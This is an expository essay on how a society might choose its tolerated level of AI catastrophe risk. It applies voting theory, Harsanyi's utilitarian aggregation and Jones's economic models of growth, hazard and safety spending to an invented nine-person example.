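# How a society could choose its level of AI risk: social choice and mechanism design

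## The choice of a risk level and the tools for analysing it

Advanced artificial intelligence may bring large gains, such as faster economic growth and better medicine. It may also cause a catastrophe, which here means an irreversible disaster such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. If slower or more careful development makes that disaster less likely, then a society that chooses a path of AI development also chooses, knowingly or not, a probability of catastrophe, which is its risk level. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how much risk of extinction a society should tolerate in exchange for faster growth. They assume that a planner makes this choice, meaning an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone by a stated rule. Real societies have no such planner, and their members want different things and disagree about the danger.

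Social choice theory and mechanism design both deal with that situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the first as the study of how a group can turn individual inputs, such as votes, preferences or measures of welfare, into one collective decision. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in the eighteenth century, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in the 1950s. Mechanism design studies the related problem of how to build rules for people who know more than the rule-maker and who pursue their own ends.

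### One risk level for everyone

People can decide for themselves whether to take many risks. A patient can accept or decline a dangerous operation, for example, and bears the result of that choice. But the risk of an AI catastrophe is shared. An extinction caused by an AI company would kill people who have never used an AI system along with the head of the company. If one person would accept a 5% chance of catastrophe and a neighbour would accept none, they cannot both have what they want, and neither can buy a different level of risk for themselves.

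The people who build AI nevertheless set the level, because their decisions impose risk on everyone else. Economists call this an externality, which is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. The textbook case is a factory whose smoke drifts over the next town while the owner breathes clean air. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that an AI catastrophe, by contrast, would strike all the developers too. In the paper's model of a race between developers, a worse catastrophe does not slow the race, because the loss appears in every developer's payoff and so cancels out of the condition that fixes when each of them deploys. The result shows that sharing a danger is not enough to make people restrain themselves, though it applies to rivals under pressure, and a developer with no competitor would presumably reason differently.

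### Who decides, by what rule, and with what enforcement

Arguments about AI risk often fail to separate the questions of who decides, what rule they use, and how the decision is enforced.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel asked who has the right to choose the principles for AI when people hold competing values, and whether the choice can be made without some people imposing their views on the rest. He was writing about the values that developers build into AI systems, but the same questions apply to the risk level. Developers, ministers, an electorate or a randomly drawn assembly of citizens could choose it. Growiec and Prettner expect that a handful of political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably take the gamble "on everyone's behalf". They think these people's public conduct suggests an unusually low aversion to existential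 risk, and that competition may push them further. Humanity as a whole would then act less cautiously than its average member. They offer no measurements for this conjecture, but it explains why the risk level could depend on who decides, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

Settling who takes part leaves the rule open. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, keep the two apart when they discuss how developers should combine conflicting human judgments in training a language model. They give an example with 23 voters who rank three options, here X, Y and Z:

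- Under the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, Z wins.
- Under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and then compares the rest, X wins.
- Under ranked pairs, which compares the options two at a time and drops the narrowest majority when the majorities run in a circle, Y wins.

Voters' preferences are the same in every count, but each option wins under one of the three rules. "Let the people decide" is therefore an incomplete instruction without a voting rule.

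A society must also enforce its choice. Even if it chooses a low risk level by an excellent procedure, the actual level may be high because developers ignore the choice or the regulator cannot see what they are doing. Both choosing and enforcing can be done through mechanisms, which are rules that turn what participants report or do into a decision, payments or limits. Elections, taxes on dangerous work and caps on the amount of it are all mechanisms. The answers to the three questions can be combined in many ways. For example, a parliament could choose by majority and enforce the choice with a tax, or an agency could choose by adding up welfare and enforce the choice with a cap. A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good outcome. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which models AI systems as rules for collective choice, acknowledges that a democratised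 process does not guarantee beneficial results, but argues that people cannot meaningfully control AI without one.

### Nine people and three paths

A small example makes the rules easier to compare, and later sections return to it. Nine people must choose one path of AI development for all of them:

- **Halt** stops development and carries no risk of catastrophe.
- **Slow** carries a 2% risk.
- **Fast** carries a 10% risk.

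The nine people fall into three groups of three. Those in group A are in poor health and need medical progress, so they gain a great deal if fast development succeeds. Those in group B gain something from AI, but no more from Fast than from Slow. Those in group C are already comfortable and gain very little either way.

Welfare numbers measure how well each person's life goes. Catastrophe is worth 0 and Halt is worth 1 for everyone, and the other values lie on that scale. All the numbers are invented and are not estimates of AI's real danger or benefits.

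Since Slow and Fast are gambles, comparing them takes one more step. Expected welfare is the welfare of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over the outcomes. A member of group A who faces Fast has a 90% chance of a life worth 1.50 and a 10% chance of catastrophe:

0.90 × 1.50 + 0.10 × 0 = 1.350

Under Slow the same person can expect 0.98 × 1.05 = 1.029. The table gives the results for all three groups.

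| Per person | Halt | Slow, if it succeeds | Slow, expected | Fast, if it succeeds | Fast, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1.000 | 1.05 | 1.029 | 1.50 | 1.350 |
| Group B | 1.000 | 1.10 | 1.078 | 1.10 | 0.990 |
| Group C | 1.000 | 1.01 | 0.990 | 1.02 | 0.918 |
| **Sum for all nine** | **9.00** | | **9.29** | | **9.77** |

If people prefer whatever gives them more expected welfare, the table also determines their preference orderings. A preference ordering ranks all the options from best to worst. It must be complete, so the person can compare any two options, and transitive, so someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Group A ranks Fast first, then Slow, then Halt. Group B ranks Slow first, then Halt, then Fast, because the extra 8 percentage points of risk brings them no benefit. Group C ranks Halt first, then Slow, then Fast.

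Each group would prefer Halt if the risk of Fast were high enough, but their limits are far apart. If success is worth *s*, the gamble beats Halt as long as (1 − risk) × *s* is greater than 1, so the limit is a risk of 1 − 1/*s*. That is 33% for group A, about 9% for group B and about 2% for group C. The groups agree on all the facts, including the probability of catastrophe, and differ only in what they stand to gain.

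The Pareto principle, the least controversial in the field, holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. It would rule out a fourth path with the benefits of Slow and a 5% risk, because all nine would prefer Slow. But it can't help society choose among Halt, Slow and Fast, because whichever two are compared, at least one group prefers each.

The example also shows the size of the externality. Suppose that a member of group A runs the only AI company and can choose alone. By moving from Slow to Fast, this developer gains 0.321 in expected welfare, even after accounting for the 10% chance of dying in the catastrophe. The other two members of group A each gain the same amount. Each member of group B loses 0.088 and each member of group C loses 0.072, a total loss of about 0.48 for the six of them. If the nine had agreed on Slow, the developer would still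 have a reason to break the agreement, so upholding it would require removing that reason or blocking the move.

### Three rules, three answers

Suppose first that a planner adds up the expected welfare of all nine people and picks the path with the highest sum. Philosophers call this rule classical utilitarianism. The planner picks Fast, at 9.77 against 9.29 for Slow and 9.00 for Halt, because the large gains of three people outweigh the smaller losses of six.

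This answer depends on comparing welfare between people. Arrow rejected such comparisons, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The only comparison the sum needs is a common unit of welfare, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so that a gain of 0.1 means the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. Without that unit, the result can change. Suppose one unit on group A's scale stood for only 40% as much welfare as one unit on everybody else's. In the common unit, the sums would be 7.44 for Slow, 7.34 for Fast and 7.20 for Halt, so the planner would choose Slow, although nobody's own ranking of the paths would have changed. Setting Halt at 1 for everyone is also a comparison of this kind, since it assumes that sick people have as much to lose in a catastrophe as healthy people.

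The planner must also learn the numbers, and asking people for them invites exaggeration. If one member of group B claims that a successful Slow path would be worth 1.70 to them, when it would really be worth 1.10, the sum for Slow rises to 9.88. Slow then overtakes Fast, and the person who lied gets their favourite path. Members of group A could inflate their own numbers in reply. A mechanism is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, so adding up the reported numbers is not strategy-proof.

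Now let the nine vote on the paths two at a time. Slow beats Halt by six votes to three, with groups A and B in favour. It also beats Fast by six to three, this time with groups B and C in favour. Slow therefore wins under majority voting. Fast, which had the highest sum, loses to Halt as well and comes last. A vote needs no common unit of welfare, because it only counts how many people prefer one path to another. For the same reason it gives a sick person's gain of 0.321 from Fast no more weight than a healthy person's loss of 0.072. (If each person could name only a favourite, the three paths would tie with three votes each, so here too the details of the rule matter.)

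Or the nine may decide that nobody should expose people to such a danger without their agreement. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study rules of this type. In their framework, people report how much they value each option and which options they find acceptable. The simplest rule allows an option if the share of people who accept it reaches a fixed consent threshold. They mention that some settings demand a threshold such as 90%, while 40% may be enough in others.

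With nine people, 90% comes to 8.1, so all nine must agree. Suppose people accept a path if it gives them at least as much expected welfare as Halt. Three people accept Fast, six accept Slow and nine accept Halt, so only Halt passes. At a threshold of 60%, Slow would pass as well. This result depends on using Halt as the baseline. If the members of group A refused to accept a future without new treatments, Halt would fail too, and no path would have society's consent. Dong and colleagues allow for this, since under their rules all, some or none of the options may pass.

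So the same nine people, with the same beliefs and interests, face a 10% risk of catastrophe under the sum, 2% under majority rule and zero under the consent threshold.

In economic models too, a policy can produce a net gain without having everyone's consent. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models households and the owners of AI companies. AI development in this model is efficient, meaning that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. Sufficiently risk-averse households still veto it, even though the veto reduces their consumption, because they could lose their place in the economy and cannot insure against that. If they can buy stakes in the AI companies, they no longer veto efficient development, provided that a veto would reduce their consumption only slightly.

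Compensation would also change the nine-person example. To accept Fast, each member of group C would need about 0.09 more welfare after success, and each member of group B about 0.01. If each member of group A could transfer slightly more than 0.10, all nine would accept Fast, and group A would still expect about 1.26 per person, well above what they would get under Slow. The example excludes such transfers. Part of group A's gain is better health, which they cannot give away, and a transfer that depends on success would not be made if the catastrophe came first.

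## Choosing the risk that maximises expected welfare

A planner who maximises total expected welfare chooses Fast for the nine people, although six of them prefer Slow. The six could fairly ask why the total should decide. The best-known answer is from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that a society that accepts some modest conditions on how to compare gambles has little choice but to add up welfare.

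### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved what economists now call the aggregation theorem. It has three premises:

- Each person ranks gambles by their expected utility.
- Society ranks gambles by expected utility too.
- The Pareto principle holds ex ante, which means that it applies to people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out.

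If all three hold, society must rank gambles by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

"Utility" here means von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, a number that represents a person's preferences over gambles. The person's best outcome has a utility of 1 and their worst has a utility of 0. If they are indifferent between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that a person has such a scale if their preferences over gambles are complete, transitive, independent and continuous. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect into two gambles never changes which one the person prefers. Continuity requires that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth taking for some gain. Somebody who would refuse even the tiniest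 probability of extinction, whatever the gain, violates continuity, so the theorem does not apply to them.

The proof is easier to follow with two people, and *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a version with almost no mathematics. Suppose Ada and Ben can each get either a good result or the worst one, and compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives them both the good result and tails gives them both the worst. In the second, heads gives Ada the good result and Ben the worst, and tails does the reverse.

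Ada has a 50% chance of her good result either way, and so does Ben. Since neither of them has a reason to prefer one toss, the Pareto principle makes society indifferent as well. But society also ranks gambles by expected utility. If *S* is the social value of an outcome, and the outcome that is worst for both counts as 0, indifference means that

½ *S*(good for both) + ½ × 0 = ½ *S*(good for Ada only) + ½ *S*(good for Ben only)

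Multiplying by two shows that the value of a good result for both people is the sum of the values of a good result for each one alone. When only Ada's result varies, society's ranking must match hers, so *S*(good for Ada only) is her utility multiplied by a constant, which is her weight in the sum.

The first coin toss puts Ada and Ben in danger together, as an AI catastrophe would, while the second always spares one of them. Many people don't regard the two as equally good, an intuition discussed further under shared risks. The proof also needs an outcome in which Ada flourishes and Ben suffers the worst fate, which extinction rules out. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this is harmless because ethicists can consider cases that are only logically possible.

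Anyone who rejects the sum has to give up one of the theorem's premises, and some philosophers do. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, lists several objections to the premises, including that people who care about equality for its own sake have a reason to reject the Pareto principle for prospects. However, *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of that principle still produce a ranking close to a weighted sum.

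Harsanyi's second argument starts from impartiality. In it, an observer must choose a path without knowing which of the nine people they will be, with an equal chance of being each. The observer's expected welfare is 1.09 under Fast, 1.03 under Slow and 1.00 under Halt, so they pick Fast, as the planner does.

### The weights, and what the numbers measure

The aggregation theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's welfare gets. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility has a meaning of its own. In the nine-person example, Fast stops winning once group A's welfare counts for less than about half as much as everybody else's.

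Gustafsson and Kowalczyk fill the gap with a principle of impartiality: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Together with Harsanyi's premises, this puts everyone on the same utility scale. The principle makes sense only if people's levels of welfare are comparable, which Arrow denied. Harsanyi replied that a rational and impartial person must act "as if he made quantitative interpersonal comparisons", even without the facts to support them. Any AI policy trades off some people's gains against other people's losses at some rate, so a planner who doesn't choose the weights openly still applies them implicitly.

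The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection: the theorem's utilities come from choices between gambles, so they may not measure welfare. Suppose Ada prefers a guaranteed welfare of 5 to a coin toss between 0 and 10, which has the same average. Her utility must then rise more slowly than her welfare, perhaps as its square root. If everyone is like Ada, a planner who adds up utilities will prefer two people at 5 to one at 10 and one at 0, while a planner who adds up welfare will be indifferent. The first planner is a prioritarian, someone who gives extra weight to gains for the worse off. Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with both views, because it only requires society to be as averse to inequality between people as each person is to risk in their own life.

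In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) traces the problem to a mismatch. On his and Sen's account, expected utility theory only orders outcomes from worse to better, but utilitarianism also requires a measure of how much they differ. In Harsanyi's defence, Mongin (1994) restated the theorem in the framework that theorists use for other characterisations of utilitarianism, and argued that at least one of Sen's main objections can be met there. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) also disputed Sen's verdict that Harsanyi's results were hardly relevant to ethics. Greaves goes furthest, arguing that before decision theory the word "well-being" had no settled scale, so Harsanyi was free to supply one. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Weymark concedes that a reply by John Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory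 that he and Sen had overlooked, but he finds the reply inadequate on normative grounds.

The objection seems less damaging to the choice of a risk level than to utilitarianism as a philosophy. The planner needs to know how people trade a chance of gain against a chance of disaster, and von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe exactly that. The objection does matter if the planner measures welfare in some other way. Health economists, for example, ask people how many years in good health they would accept in place of a longer life in poor health. Multiplying the answers by probabilities would ignore how people feel about risk.

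Mongin and Pivato (2018) stress that neither of Harsanyi's theorems extends well to people who hold their own subjective probabilities. This further limit matters more for AI because people disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

To get from the principle to an actual risk level, the planner needs a model. The most influential one is by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In the simple version that Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets out, society uses advanced AI for *T* years and then stops. AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate *g*, so consumption grows from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀ exp(*gT*). It also creates a hazard δ, which is the chance of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. The probability of surviving all *T* years is exp(−δ*T*). If death has a utility of zero and *u*(*c*) is the utility of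 consuming *c*, the planner chooses *T* to maximise

exp(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*)

Another year of AI raises utility by *u*′(*c*) × *gc*, where *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little extra consumption. It also costs δ × *u*(*c*), the chance of losing everything. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which gives

*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) *c*) = *g* / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The right side is the growth from AI per unit of hazard. Population size cancels because everyone shares both the gain and the danger.

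Jones values life the way governments do when they judge safety rules, using what economists call the value of a statistical life. This figure is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks of death. A person who would pay $10,000 to escape a 1-in-1,000 chance of death values their life, in this sense, at $10 million, which is roughly the American figure. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, it comes to about $250,000 a year, or around six times average consumption of $40,000.

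With *g* at 10% and δ at 1%, a year of AI adds 10% to consumption. At the start, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so the risk is equivalent to a loss of 1% × 6, or 6%, and the planner uses AI. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption. When a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the loss reaches 10% and the planner stops.

How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which economists measure by relative risk aversion. At a value of 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling someone's consumption halves the worth of an extra dollar to them. At 2 it cuts that worth to a quarter, and at 3 to an eighth. The table shows the results for a hazard of 1% a year. The last column, which follows from Jones's formulas, shows how much utility would rise if consumption became infinite.

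| Relative risk aversion | Consumption grows by a factor of | Years of AI use | Chance of catastrophe | Largest possible rise in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% | no limit |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | 17% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | 8% |

A planner with log utility therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. Facing the same technology and danger, a planner with a risk aversion of 2 stops after four and a half years and accepts a 4% chance.

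If the hazard is 2% instead of 1%, none of these planners uses AI, because the first year would bring a loss of 12% and a gain of only 10%. The break-even hazard is about 1.7% a year. Jones says that his two hazard values are "completely made up", and nobody can currently measure the hazard well enough to say whether it is above or below 1.7%. The model therefore cannot determine what a government should do, but it does show which facts and values the decision would depend on.

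### Why curvature matters so much

With a risk aversion of 2, today's utility is 6 on Jones's scale and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. A 57% rise in consumption brings more than a third of that possible gain. Running AI for the full 40 years would lift utility to 6.98, but with a 67% chance of survival and death counted as zero, the expected value is only 4.7, below the 6 that people have without AI. Under log utility, extra consumption loses value more slowly, so the same 40 years lift utility from 6 to 10, for an expected value of 6.7.

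Jones gets the same pattern from a richer model, in which society takes the whole risk at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, it grows by 10%. The highest risk worth taking is 35% when risk aversion is just above 1, 4.9% when it is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3. He then replaces fast growth with a singularity that makes consumption infinite overnight. At a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk rises only from 4.9% to 7.1%. It would be 14% if consumption without AI stayed at today's level for ever, but ordinary growth makes the alternative to AI better and halves that figure.

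*Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari, 2023) suggests that the evidence may not point to reassuringly high risk aversion. Studies find that the value of a statistical life rises by about 0.5% to 1% when income rises by 1%. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calculates that this implies a risk aversion of only about 0.3 to 0.8. (The date on the slides is evidently a mistake, since they discuss a paper from 2025.)

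In Jones's simple model, with *g* at 10% and δ at 1%, a planner whose risk aversion is below 0.9 never stops using AI. Expected utility keeps growing as the chance of survival falls towards zero, because the few worlds that survive become rich enough to outweigh all those that don't.

It seems better to conclude that the extrapolation has gone wrong than to accept this result. The studies compare people at incomes that exist today, so a planner who applies their results to consumption 50 or 1,000 times higher is guessing. Jones considers only curvature values of 1 and above. He finds it "unappealing" that log utility would justify any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for a singularity, and he notes that much of economics assumes values above 1. But a planner who chooses the curvature because its consequences look sensible is putting a judgment about how much risk is acceptable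 into the model before calculating an answer.

### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones's cautious results hold only if AI's sole benefit is to make people richer. If AI also halved the ordinary death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29% at a risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at a risk aversion of 3.

Additional years of life do not lose their value as additional consumption does. Jones describes mortality reductions and existential risk as being "in the same units". In his model, the ordinary death rate of 1% a year and a discount rate of 1% a year reduce the value of future welfare by 2% a year. Halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5%, which makes a steady stream of welfare worth a third more. People would accept a 25% existential risk for that alone, without any rise in consumption, so the curvature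 of utility hardly matters.

In a large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. A planner with a risk aversion of 2 should reject risks that high if AI brings only growth, but should readily accept them if AI also doubles the human lifespan. The case for accepting them therefore depends mainly on medical progress. Nobody knows whether AI could halve death rates, and Jones's calculation doesn't account for how much of the medical progress a slower and safer path would deliver anyway. A planner needs that comparison, because only the extra benefits of a faster path can justify its extra risk.

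The model leaves out other things too. Safety research might reduce the danger, and Jones acknowledges that waiting may then be better than either using AI now or giving it up. However, *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites the argument that faster technological progress can bring safety sooner. It also notes that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Jones's planner also treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and the weight the planner gives to future generations can greatly raise or lower the acceptable risk.

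### Paying to make AI safer

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the planner can accept the danger or refuse it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes the development of AI for granted and considers how much people should pay to make it less dangerous. Jones calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, that would justify spending 5% to 10% of income every year, provided that the money removed the whole risk. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

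Money would probably remove only part of the risk, so the full model adds assumptions about how well it works. In the baseline case:

- The risk of extinction is 1%, and it falls due once, after ten years.
- Unlimited spending could eliminate half of that risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, which would take the risk from 1% to 0.75%.
- Relative risk aversion is 2, and people give no weight to future generations.

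The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If one assumption is changed at a time, the best level of spending ranges from 5.9% of GDP, if only a fifth of the risk can be removed, to 29.5%, if people also care about one future generation as large as their own.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with parameters drawn at random, including a risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is optimal when the risk is very small or when money does little to reduce it. In the baseline case, either lowering the risk to 0.1% or making spending a fifth as effective would be enough to make all spending wasteful. The 65% figure depends on the ranges Jones chose for the parameters, so it is not the probability that spending is worthwhile.

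Jones has publicly asked for less than his model recommends. In slides from August 2025, he called spending $100 billion, or about a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. He told Gilson (2026), who profiled his work for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The article gives a minimum of 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

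Lashkari praises the paper as "admirably bold" but doubts several of its foundations. He thinks it is less clear what the money would buy than it was in the pandemic. He notes that the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting and preventing climate change, where the trends are far more predictable. He put all American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, so Jones's baseline would have had the country spend some 16 times as much on making AI safe as on AI itself. It's hard to see how safety research could absorb that much money. Lashkari also points out that most proposals for reducing the danger would change the pace of AI development too, in which case the planner cannot choose safety spending separately from speed.

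He also has doubts about expert surveys, since the framing of the questions and the respondents' own biases may inflate the probabilities. This matters less for Jones's baseline, which assumes a 1% risk, below the survey medians of at least 5%. The assumptions about the effectiveness of safety spending are more vulnerable. Jones defends them as plausible but has no data on how much a given amount of spending lowers the risk of extinction.

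### Who is the average person?

In both of Jones's models, everyone is identical. Critics can object that this leaves out the conflict between people that makes the choice hard, and Jones's formulas show how large that conflict can be. He observes that poor people should be more willing to gamble on AI than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

Under Jones's rule, people who differ only in how much they consume would choose different levels of AI risk. Suppose three people all have a risk aversion of 2 and face his 10% growth and 1% hazard, but one consumes half the American average, one the average and one twice the average. The poorest would run AI for about 11 years and accept an 11% risk of catastrophe, the middle person would stop after four and a half years, and the richest would never start.

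Using an average person can mislead a utilitarian planner too. Someone with the average consumption of these three people would choose three years of AI. A planner who adds up the three people's expected utilities, with equal weights, would choose six years and twice the risk, because the poorest person gains so much.

The same thing happens with the nine people. On average, a successful Fast path gives them a life worth about 1.21, so a representative person would prefer Fast to Halt at any risk below 17%. None of the nine has that limit. Group A's is about twice as high, and those of groups B and C are well below it. At a risk of 15%, someone who studied only the average person would conclude that Fast is worth it, although six of the nine would be better off if AI development stopped.

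A defender of the planner can correctly reply that Harsanyi's theorem does not require people to be identical. It covers people who want different things, and the sum is a way of settling their conflict. The defender could therefore answer much of the criticism with a better model that includes rich and poor, sick and healthy people. But the members of group C would still face a 10% risk of death under Fast, without compensation, so that others could live better.

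The planner might ask group C to imagine not knowing which group they belonged to. Even then, people may not choose by average welfare. Greaves notes that the philosopher John Rawls thought they would choose what is best for whoever ends up worst off. If the nine judged each path by the expected welfare of its worst-off group, Fast would score 0.918, Slow 0.990 and Halt 1.000, so they would choose to stop AI development.

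## Choosing the risk level by vote

A vote doesn't require anyone to measure and compare people's welfare, as a planner would have to. It also gives each of the nine people the same say, however rich or ill they are.

### Why a majority might decide

For a choice between two options, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

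- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- It treats all voters alike, so the result stays the same if two people swap ballots.
- It treats both options alike, so the result reverses if everyone reverses their vote.
- It responds to support. If some voters switch to an option, the option never does worse, and a tie breaks in its favour.

The third condition is doubtful here. A society that votes for Slow can vote for Fast a year later, but it may never be able to correct a vote for Fast. A rule that requires a two-thirds majority for the riskier path breaks this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a rule can make sense where one side has a presumption in its favour, as an accused person does in a jury trial.

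Voting may also help the losers accept the result. Conitzer and colleagues expect that AI systems trained on people's judgments would be more widely accepted if developers used methods from social choice theory, but they have not measured this. The Rae–Taylor theorem gives losers one reason to accept a result. It shows that if a person is equally likely to favour either of two options, majority rule gives them the best chance of being on the winning side. This is a good reason to accept some losses over hundreds of ordinary votes, but a weaker one here, because people who lose a vote on Fast may not live until the next one.

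Another argument for voting is that large groups are good at judging facts. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters judge a factual question independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. If nine voters each have a 60% chance of judging correctly whether a technology is safe, their majority is right 73% of the time, and that chance approaches 100% as more people vote. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority of nine is right 27% of the time, and a larger electorate does worse. Adding voters also doesn't help much if they follow a few opinion leaders, because the majority is then no more reliable than those few. Voters may not meet either condition when judging AI risk, because nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe and most people hear about the danger from the same small set of companies and researchers.

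The main argument for voting is therefore that it gives people an equal say. The ballot must also offer the right options. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* lists several points at which the public could help decide how developers build an AI system, and the first is whether to build it at all. On that view, the ballot should include Halt as an option.

### Arrow's theorem

With three or more options, majority rule can run into trouble, and Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble is general. He asked which rules can turn people's preference orderings into one ordering for society, and he required the rule to meet five conditions. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), they are:

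- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual orderings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a complete and transitive ordering, possibly with ties.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers X to Y, society ranks X above Y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** society's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank X and Y.
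- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences always become society's preferences.

Arrow proved that if there are at least two people and more than two options, no rule meets all five.

Counting only first choices violates independence, as the example of the nine people shows. Slow and Fast tie with three votes each. If the members of group C had ranked Slow above Halt, Slow would have led Fast by six to three, although nobody would have changed their mind about Slow and Fast. Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence and every other condition except social ordering, which it fails because majority preferences can form a cycle.

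Scholars draw different lessons from the theorem. The political scientist William Riker read it as a proof that government by the will of the people is impossible. Amartya Sen concluded that rankings alone contain too little information for good social decisions, which is a reason to go back to comparing welfare. Conitzer and colleagues hold that a society that works with rankings has to weaken independence if it wants to avoid dictators and vetoes. This seems acceptable. If many people rank Halt between Slow and Fast, that is a clue to how strongly they feel about the two, and a society may want to use it.

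### Can voters gain by lying?

Arrow took people's preferences as known. Voters can misreport them, however, and a second theorem concerns the rules under which they would never want to. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that no rule for picking a winner can do all of the following:

- accept every possible combination of orderings
- always pick exactly one winner
- allow at least three options to win under some combination of votes
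- avoid a dictator, whose preferences always settle the result
- be strategy-proof.

For example, suppose each of the nine people names a favourite and the chair breaks ties in favour of the riskiest path. If everyone votes honestly, the three paths tie and Fast wins. But if one member of group C names Slow instead of Halt, Slow wins with four votes to three for Fast and two for Halt. That voter prefers Slow to Fast, so they get a better result by misreporting their favourite.

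According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees see nothing wrong with voting strategically for a compromise that one prefers to the likely winner. Manipulation also requires detailed knowledge of how other people will vote, which individual voters rarely have. A party or company that polls the electorate and instructs its supporters is better able to manipulate a vote.

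### Options on a line

Both theorems require a rule that can handle every possible combination of preferences. If people's preferences about AI risk follow a simple pattern, a society can avoid both impossibilities.

The three paths can be ranked from least to most risky: Halt, Slow, Fast. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite option in such a ranking and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. Tax rates are a standard example, since a person who wants a rate of 30% will usually prefer 40% to 50%. All three groups fit this pattern, with group A favouring Fast, group B Slow and group C Halt.

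In 1948 Duncan Black proved that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote. Ordered from safest to riskiest, the nine favourites here are three for Halt, three for Slow and three for Fast, so the median is the fifth, Slow. Slow beats Fast by six votes to three because the six people who favour Halt or Slow like a path less as its risk rises above Slow. It beats Halt by the same margin because the six who favour Slow or Fast like a path less as its risk falls below Slow.

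The median rule is also strategy-proof, another result that *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits to Black. A member of group A gains nothing by voting for something riskier than Fast, because their ballot was already on the risky side of the median and would stay there. They could shift the median only by voting on the other side of it, which would move the result further from what they want.

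Moulin's *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980) identifies every strategy-proof rule that asks voters only for their favourite point, treats them all alike and never chooses an option when everyone prefers another. Each of these rules adds some fixed ballots, fewer than the number of voters, to the real ones and chooses the median.

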